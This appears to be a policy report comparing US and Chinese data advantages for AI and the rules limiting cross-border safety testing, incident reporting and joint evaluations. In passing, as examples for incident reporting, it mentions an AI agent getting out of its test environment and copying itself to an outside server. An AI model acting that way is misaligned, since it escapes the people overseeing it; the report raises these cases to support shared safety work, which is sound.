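China has a large lead in robot hardware. It installs about nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States, according to the Stanford index. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new installations in China in 2024 and about 34,000 in the United States. Humanoid robots are still rare. Graylin estimates that Unitree, one of the best-known Chinese makers, produced between 5,000 and 10,000 full humanoids in 2025, with people doing about 80 percent of the assembly work.

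Graylin considers the hardware advantage durable but finds that software, training and the control of hands and arms hold Chinese robots back. More data could help with these weaknesses. In the state-funded centers, operators wearing headsets or gloves spend many hours a day guiding robots through tasks such as folding a shirt or tightening a bolt, while cameras and sensors record every movement. The Fujian company Joyful Embodied is building a facility where robots repeat industrial tasks around the clock, according to The Star's *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (2026).

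The robot maker or the center that records the movements normally holds the data. JD's exchange for robotics data could pass some of it on, but so far the state has mainly paid for the recording, a subsidy that a government could provide without running a market.

Rivals can pay for recording too. The American start-up Generalist AI reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation and was adding 10,000 hours a week, which 250 people could record by working 40 hours each. Some Chinese data is also available abroad. The Shanghai company AgiBot has released more than a million recorded robot movements for free non-commercial use, and Joyful Embodied is working with companies in Indonesia. China may be able to record more hours for the same money, but a well-funded rival would probably need no more than a year or two to build a similar collection.

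### Driverless cars

Carmakers and robotaxi companies collect driving data from their own vehicles and have little reason to sell it to competitors. Exchanges list some driving data, but the leading developers rely on their own fleets. The US and Chinese fleets are of similar size. Waymo, Google's sister company, reported 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in April 2025, and Baidu reported the same weekly number of driverless rides that October. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver.

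Data localization shapes this industry more than the exchanges do, because it keeps Chinese street video from foreign companies. It would produce a lasting advantage only if a system trained in one country needed a huge amount of new data to work in another. The British company Wayve reported in 2025 that 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks, were enough for its British-trained system to perform as well in the United States as in Britain. This is the company's own figure, and it applies to cars with a driver ready to take over. Robotaxis need much stronger evidence of safety, including how they handle rare events that 500 hours would almost certainly miss.

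Developers can also simulate the rare events. An engineer can turn one real recording of a child stepping off a curb into thousands of practice cases by varying the child's speed, the light and the position of parked cars. Simulation is less reliable for local habits, such as how scooter riders behave at a crossing in Chengdu, so each country's companies are likely to have an advantage on their own roads. That advantage helps them in their home market but does not amount to a lead in AI.

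### Factory records

A factory's owner normally controls its records, but the company that built the machines may also receive readings for maintenance. Some data from Chinese factories may therefore also be held by foreign companies. Foreign companies made about 43 percent of the industrial robots installed in China in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and some may receive service data from them where contracts and Chinese law allow.

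Little of this data moves through a state market. China has been testing trusted data spaces, secure sites where a developer can train on other companies' records and take away only the finished model. Ran Guo, one of Graylin's co-authors, visited one in Shanghai and found something like an ordinary computer room with extra security. Guo reports that companies are reluctant to put their key data there. People at industry meetings also complained that each company labels and formats its records differently. Several argued for choosing a specific problem, such as predicting when a pump will fail, before deciding which records to collect.

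Even clean records often don't transfer from one site to another. A model that learns the vibration patterns of worn bearings in one steel mill may raise false alarms in another with faster rollers, a different lubricant or differently placed sensors. A mill's data also loses value when the owner replaces the machines. Physics-based simulation works well for the normal behavior of known equipment but less well for dirt, wear and operators' improvised repairs.

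A rival therefore can't simply generate the records, but it doesn't need the Chinese ones either. An American developer that wants to sell to American mills needs records from similar mills. The country with more factories can offer its developers more places to learn. That would help with any general skills that apply across many machines, but the size of the gain is unknown.

### Health records

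Graylin calls data the "most underrated asymmetry" between the two countries, mainly because of health care. One Chinese firm described having free access to data on roughly 300 million patients a year, covering more than 4,000 types of test, and Graylin knows of no similar arrangement in the United States or the EU. If this one firm's account is accurate, the advantage comes from the state opening records directly rather than from data exchanges, where the firm would have to pay.

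Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital software, pools de-identified records from its customers in a database called Cosmos, which covered about 300 million patients by 2025. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler et al., 2025) trained models on records from 118 million of those patients and found that predictions improved steadily with more data and parameters. This supports the view that more health records are valuable. Cosmos also shows that a private American company can assemble them, while European researchers are still waiting for the European Health Data Space.

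Long-term records are harder to replace because years of follow-up can't be collected quickly. Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai presented a 15-year study of 150,000 people. Its model predicted serious heart problems over ten years with an AUC of about 0.78. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a person who falls ill than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But Britain started earlier with UK Biobank, which recruited half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010.

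Health models sometimes work well on populations they weren't trained on. Shmatko and colleagues (2025, *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*) trained a model on 400,000 UK Biobank participants, and it was only somewhat less accurate when they tested it unchanged on 1.9 million Danes. Hospital tools can do much worse. When University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis alert in 2021, its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Sepsis alerts depend on how staff order tests and record results, which differ between hospitals, while the order in which people develop diseases varies less from place to place.

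This limits what Chinese developers can gain abroad from Chinese records, and foreign developers face the same limit in China. Gains within China may also come slowly. Guo found that hospitals and companies had not settled who should pay for medical AI, and that narrow tools attached to something the public insurer already covers, such as a scanner, earn money more easily than general medical models.

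### Surveillance

Police departments hold most of the relevant video, and the facial-recognition study found that they shared it with companies through contracts, not exchanges. Competitors have found other sources. The American company Clearview AI collected more than 30 billion face pictures from the web, and the Dutch privacy regulator fined it in 2024. In 2025 the Japanese company NEC announced that it had come first in the US government's test of searching for a face among 12 million people, with an error rate of 0.07 percent. A company can therefore lead in accuracy without access to Chinese police video, although China still leads in exports.

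### How quickly an advantage would fade

Any head start in data shrinks as the data ages. Suppose a Chinese company starts with a million useful hours of robot recordings, an American rival starts with none, and the recordings lose half their usefulness each year because the robots change. If both record 500,000 new hours a year, the Chinese company still has the equivalent of a million hours after two years, while the rival has 750,000. With the exponent that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted for text, the rival's data-related error would be only 11 percent higher.

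If the Chinese company instead keeps recording nine times as much as its rival, it ends up with nine times as many useful hours, and the rival's data-related error stays more than twice as high. The exponent may not hold for robots, but either way a lasting advantage requires a faster flow of new data, not just a large stock.

By that standard, the five fields compare as follows. The entries are judgments based on the evidence above, not measurements:

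| Field | How fast the data ages | Use at other sites | Can simulation replace it? | Chance of a durable Chinese edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | Within a few years, as hands and sensors change | Good between similar robots | Partly; weak on touch and grip | Low to moderate |
| Driverless cars | Slowly for general skills, faster for maps and road layouts | Good with some local data | Largely, except local habits | Low |
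| Factory records | Until the machines change | Often poor | Partly; weak on wear and faults | Moderate in some industries |
| Health records | Slowly | Mixed | Poorly | Low to moderate |
| Surveillance | Over several years | Good | Partly | Low in accuracy, higher in exports |

Factory records have the best chance of giving Chinese developers an advantage because China has more factories and its flow of new data is hard to match. But a developer that sees one factory's records learns mostly about that factory, so the advantage depends on access to records from many owners. A well-run market could make the most difference here, but this is also the data Chinese companies have been least willing to share.

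## Safety cooperation: what data rules allow laboratories and governments to share

Testers who want to know whether another country's AI model could help someone build a weapon often need material from abroad. Rules that keep data inside a country can restrict this sharing, but little of the material consists of the personal or industrial records those rules cover. Older rules on weapons technology and software flaws restrict more of it.

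### What a joint safety test exchanges

Cooperation on AI safety can involve five kinds of material:

- Test results are scores and written findings.
- Incident reports describe harm or near misses, such as an AI agent getting out of its test environment.
- Hazard test sets are questions and tasks that measure dangerous skills.
- User logs are real conversations, which reveal how people try to misuse a model.
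- Model access can mean sending questions through an interface or receiving the trained parameters.

The main limits on sending each kind abroad are:

| Material | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Few, unless officials class them as important data | Few, apart from companies' trade secrets | Few, unless classified |
| Incident reports | Unpublished software flaws may go abroad only to the product's maker | Regulators may share confidential reports only under a confidentiality arrangement | Few, unless classified |
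| Hazard test sets | Export licenses for weapons-related technology | Export licenses for weapons-related technology | Export licenses, and a ban on sharing nuclear weapon designs |
| User logs | Personal data rules, with an assessment for large or sensitive sets | A legal basis for even one person's data | Limits on bulk deals with China, with exemptions for government business |
| Model access | Open-weight models are free to download | No specific data rule | Companies exclude users in China, and blacklisted institutes face license requirements |

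China's ban on giving data to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval may also apply. Violations can cost up to 5 million yuan (about $740,000), according to trade consultant Nigel Cory's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026). Cory cites a law firm's finding that the rule seems to cover every type of data and doesn't define what counts as a transfer. A scientific testing institute probably isn't a law enforcement agency, but the EU's AI Office might count as one because it can fine developers, so a Chinese company could hesitate to send it an incident report.

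### One joint evaluation under three sets of rules

Suppose a Shanghai institute, the French government's AI evaluation institute and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly test a Chinese open-weight model and an American model available only through its developer's interface. The teams want to know whether either model helps an untrained person make a dangerous virus or break into a company's network.

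All three teams can download the Chinese model. The Shanghai team can't buy access to the American one, because the leading American developers do not serve China. Even with special permission, the team's thousands of test questions would look much like the distillation those developers are trying to stop. Some Chinese institutes also face US export restrictions. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped organize a 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western safety researchers, but a year later the US Commerce Department put it on its export blacklist. The simplest solution is for CAISI to test the American model and share the scores.

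The teams then need questions about viruses. American and European export controls generally exempt published information, so the teams can share questions drawn from journal articles across borders. Sharing an unpublished laboratory method might require a license. A good set of questions and answers is also partly an instruction manual, so each team would probably keep its own set secret even if the law allowed sharing. They could agree on a format and a level of difficulty and write their questions separately.

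Real conversations are harder to share. Suppose the developers have logs from 20,000 users who tried to get around the safeguards, and many mention the user's health. Exporting them from most of China would require a security assessment. The French team would need a legal basis for each transfer, and CAISI can't use the EU-US privacy framework, which is for companies. An American developer could not sell such logs to Shanghai, although the US rule exempts official government business. The teams could avoid all three sets of rules by inventing 20,000 conversations that use the same tricks.

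The worst problem would arise if a test revealed a dangerous ability, for example if the Chinese model found an unknown flaw in a widely used router and wrote a working attack. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 would let the Shanghai team warn the router's maker, even a foreign one, but not tell the French or American teams until the flaw was public. The American team could face a similar limit if its government decided to keep the flaw secret for intelligence work.

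The teams could therefore complete most of the evaluation by exchanging methods and scores, but they would have to trust one another's results on any model or test set that stayed private.

### Joint tests so far

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, began work in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American, British and Singaporean institutes first tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, multilingual ability and its tendency to invent facts. They found that small differences in method could change the scores. A second exercise in 2025 checked two models' safeguards with more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin. A third tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and cyberattack skills.

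The models in the first two exercises were open-weight, so each institute could run its own copy. British and American testers examined Kimi K3 the same way in 2026, without needing China's cooperation. However, Graylin and colleagues cite reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering export restrictions on its most capable models, including unreleased ones. Such restrictions would obstruct foreign safety testing more than any of China's current data rules do.

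China is not a member of the network. In February 2025 Chinese institutes formed their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, as a spokesman repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Chinese experts do not seem opposed to joint testing. Several told Graylin, unprompted, that they would support an international standard for safety evaluation modeled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China has also held a government dialogue on AI with Britain, a network member.

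China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that cooperation among researchers outside government grew while official cooperation broke down. Its examples are a shared glossary of AI terms and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization, runs its own tests of leading models. Its report for early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was not.

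### Testing on data that stays put

Testers can also send the model to the data. The hospitals in Shanghai, Frankfurt and Boston, with 50,000 chest scans each, could run the same tumor detector on their own computers and report only the share of tumors it found. If it found 94 percent in Frankfurt, 93 percent in Boston and 81 percent in Shanghai, testers would learn that it performed worse in Shanghai without any scan crossing a border. Organizers used MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, this way in 2022 to evaluate 41 brain tumor models at 32 health care sites on six continents.

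Graylin sees Chinese health records as a reason to build such a pool for testing, since both countries would learn whether their models work on other populations without giving up their strategic positions. The hospitals would still have to label tumors the same way, and the detector's owner would have to trust the hospitals not to copy it.

A test needs more protection when both the model and the questions are secret. The tester and the developer can load both into a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a computer that some data sellers hope to use, and take out only the score. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute tried this with a small stand-in model. Before the test, each side can also publish a hash of its file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector who later sees the questions can use the hash to confirm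 that nobody swapped them.

Sealed hardware still requires trust, because both sides must believe that the chip has no backdoor. The leading makers are American, so a Chinese institute has more reason to worry than an American one. Neither method can establish that the model a developer submits for testing is the one it releases, though for an open-weight model anyone can check this by comparing hashes.

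### What the US-China talks of 2026 produced

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and two years passed without another round. Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes the lack of progress to the Americans bringing technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the US to lift export controls.

In May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, he and President Xi agreed to restart talks. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans for a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. But The Next Web found that the meeting had produced no schedule, working group or signed text.

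China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

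The incident channel is the most concrete result. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. China's rule on software flaws could also stop its officials' technical advisers from sharing the most useful details, unless the government exempted itself.

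When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions no new AI agreement or November round.

Both countries also lack a single body that could run a technical exchange. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts nine American agencies and offices with some of the necessary expertise or authority, none of them clearly in charge, and describes a similar problem in China. Even a simple exchange of test results would need several agencies on each side to agree.

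### The World Data Organization

China is also building international bodies of its own. In September 2020 it proposed a Global Initiative on Data Security, which asked governments not to make their companies bring data collected abroad home for storage. In November 2024 it followed with an initiative on cooperation in cross-border data flows, but Cory says nothing further has happened with it.

The World Data Organization was founded in Beijing on March 30, 2026. Companies made up nearly 70 percent of its more than 200 members at its launch, according to *World Data Organization Launches in Beijing as “WTO for Data”*, a report by SESEC, Europe's standards representatives in China. The organization had not published a full list of members. Its chairman, Tan Tieniu, is the Communist Party secretary of Nanjing University, and its secretary-general, Yang Jie, used to chair the state-owned phone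 company China Mobile.

The World Data Organization's stated aims are to bridge the "data divide" between rich and poor countries, get more value from data and support the digital economy. Its charter includes building a library of the world's data rules, helping companies comply with them, and training and certifying people. Wang (2026) reported in *World Data Organization established to bridge global data divide* that Tan also wants it to recommend standards that would make compliance cheaper for multinationals. It is a nongovernmental body and can't make binding rules, though it has been compared to the World Trade Organization.

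Critics see it as a way of spreading Chinese policy. Cory sees it as part of a long-term strategy to build a China-friendly order for digital rules, and thinks America's withdrawal from international bodies left room for it. In *China Is Building an Alternative to the Brussels Effect on Data* (2026), the economist Francesco Decarolis calls it the conceptual opposite of the European model because it puts industrial development and the state's interests ahead of individual rights. The law firm Alston & Bird thinks it could become an alternative to the EU's adequacy decisions if members start recognizing one another's rules.

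These criticisms concern the organization's purpose because it has done little so far that anyone could judge. Its being hosted by China is not enough to show that members will adopt Chinese rules, and a company might join only to get help with exports. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which governments join, is more relevant to AI safety. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories include Russia, Brazil and Indonesia but no major Western democracy. Its early program centers on training and computing for developing countries, not on testing models.

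### Vietnam and the spread of the exchange model

Vietnam has come closest to copying China's system. Its Data Law, in force since July 2025, provides for data exchanges and lets only public bodies and state-owned companies run them. Like Chinese law, it has categories of "important" and "core" data with extra rules for sending them abroad. The Ministry of Public Security, which controls the police, runs the national data center.

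A country can have data laws similar to China's without China having pressed for them. In *The Beijing Effect*, legal scholars Erie and Streinz argue that China's influence comes partly from Chinese firms that supply networks and data centers, and partly from governments that want what those firms offer. They reject the idea that China simply exports its system of government. The Next Web claims that countries with Chinese-built infrastructure often adopt Chinese-style data rules, but it names none that has opened a data exchange as a result.

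When other countries copy China's model, the result can also work against China. Cory notes that Vietnam and Indonesia require certain companies to store data locally, which conflicts with Chinese firms' duty to hand over overseas data when Beijing asks for it. If more countries adopt China's idea that a state should control its own data, Chinese developers and officials will find foreign data harder to get. Chinese cloud companies may still gain business, which is why Alibaba's cloud division welcomed India's plans for local storage.

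### Does treating data as a strategic asset make the AI race more dangerous?

People who worry about the race point to the language both governments use. In 2021 Xi described data as changing "global competition structures", and the USCC staff write of a contest over data as "a source of national power". Officials who see data this way have reason to restrict more of it, and the other side can see each restriction as hostile. Beijing's export list already covers some foundation-model data. In his testimony on China's strategy, Cory recommended that the US build a national center for industrial robotics data, which would resemble the centers China has funded.

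A 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman helps separate the parts of this argument. Two teams race to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1. A winner with caution s avoids disaster with probability s, but caution slows a team down by the same amount. A team values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

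Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses caution s. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). To win, it has to cut its own caution to just under s − Δ, and can then expect about s − Δ. It holds back only if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader therefore can't be more cautious than Δ / e without tempting the follower to take a reckless shortcut:

| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Highest safe caution | Chance of disaster |
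|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Enmity rises | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 60% |
| The follower halves the gap | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 70% |

In this model, hostility over data raises the danger even if the data never improves an AI system. Data that improves the follower's system raises it too. China trails in general-purpose AI, so a successful Chinese data policy would narrow America's lead and leave less room for caution. The model's numbers are only illustrative, and it assumes that caution always slows development, but not every safety measure does. Testing a finished AI system with another country's questions, for example, might take a few days.

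Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. If two teams learn that they are level, neither has a lead that would let it take more precautions without falling behind. Laboratories therefore have reason to be more careful about sharing detailed capability scores than test methods or warnings, which reveal less about who is ahead.

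The opposing argument is that chips matter much more than data, so safety cooperation need not wait for a settlement on data. The 2026 talks support this. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reported that the leaders revived the AI dialogue in May without resolving their dispute over chips. If talks can restart during a dispute over the scarcer input, a dispute over data is unlikely to stop them. Data was also not among the top requests of Graylin's Chinese contacts, who wanted companies taken off American blacklists and access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

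Chips can still obstruct cooperation in a way that data does not. Some Chinese developers told Graylin that laboratories short of computing power cut corners on safety testing, and that the US would supply more chips if it cared about safety. They have an obvious interest in saying so. Carnegie rejects any deal that trades chips for safety promises. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes new friction over chips around the November meeting. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a Tsinghua University researcher argues for practical cooperation alongside the competition.

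The second argument is stronger for test methods, scores and warnings, which both sides can share without losing a commercial advantage. The first is stronger for user logs and industrial records, which laws already treat as sensitive, and where a tester's request could look like an attempt to acquire the data.

### Could shared standards build trust?

The standards that China's exchanges and the World Data Organization promote mostly concern how to describe and trade data, but safety cooperation needs a common way to describe incidents. For example, an AI agent might copy itself to an outside server. If American officials class this as a severe incident and Chinese officials class it as an ordinary security breach, Chinese officials may think an American alert is exaggerated. If China sends no alert, American officials may think it is hiding the incident. A short form with agreed categories,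 deadlines and severity levels would prevent some of these misunderstandings.

Graylin's contacts proposed such a list and shared test suites whose results both sides would accept. They cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals and on how to behave near each other's ships. The navies remained adversaries, but the agreement worked because both wanted to avoid collisions.

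Countries also disagree about what safety means. Contacts close to Chinese regulators told Graylin that in practice safety there means security and information control. Graylin concludes that proposals about AI escaping human control are unlikely to gain support in China. Misuse by criminals and terrorists is a better starting point for cooperation. A Chinese government white paper from November 2025 called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. A standard limited to chemical, biological and cyber incidents would leave out some of the gravest risks, but both governments might use it.

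### State data pools as surveillance tools and targets

Large state-run data pools make foreign partners less willing to share. The USCC staff argue that collecting and standardizing data for trade also makes the data easier for the Chinese state to use. Human Rights Watch found in 2019, for example, that police in Xinjiang had combined records from many sources in one system that flagged people for investigation, in some cases for using too much electricity.

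China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations to support intelligence work. Cory cites the translator Jeremy Daum, who doubts the law was meant to force companies to gather information. Cory considers the dispute secondary because no independent court could stop the state from taking data. American agencies also pool records. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service agreed to give immigration officials taxpayers' addresses, but a federal judge blocked the arrangement that November.

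Pooling data also makes it a more attractive target for thieves. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what appeared to be Shanghai police records on a billion people for ten bitcoin, then worth about $200,000. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check files of 21.5 million people from its personnel office. An exchange that only lists products and leaves the data with its owners avoids much of this risk, but a city that gathers its agencies' records in one place for a licensed operator does not. A pool of hazard test sets or incident reports would be smaller, but its theft could do more harm, since it would contain working attacks and the questions that dangerous models answered best.
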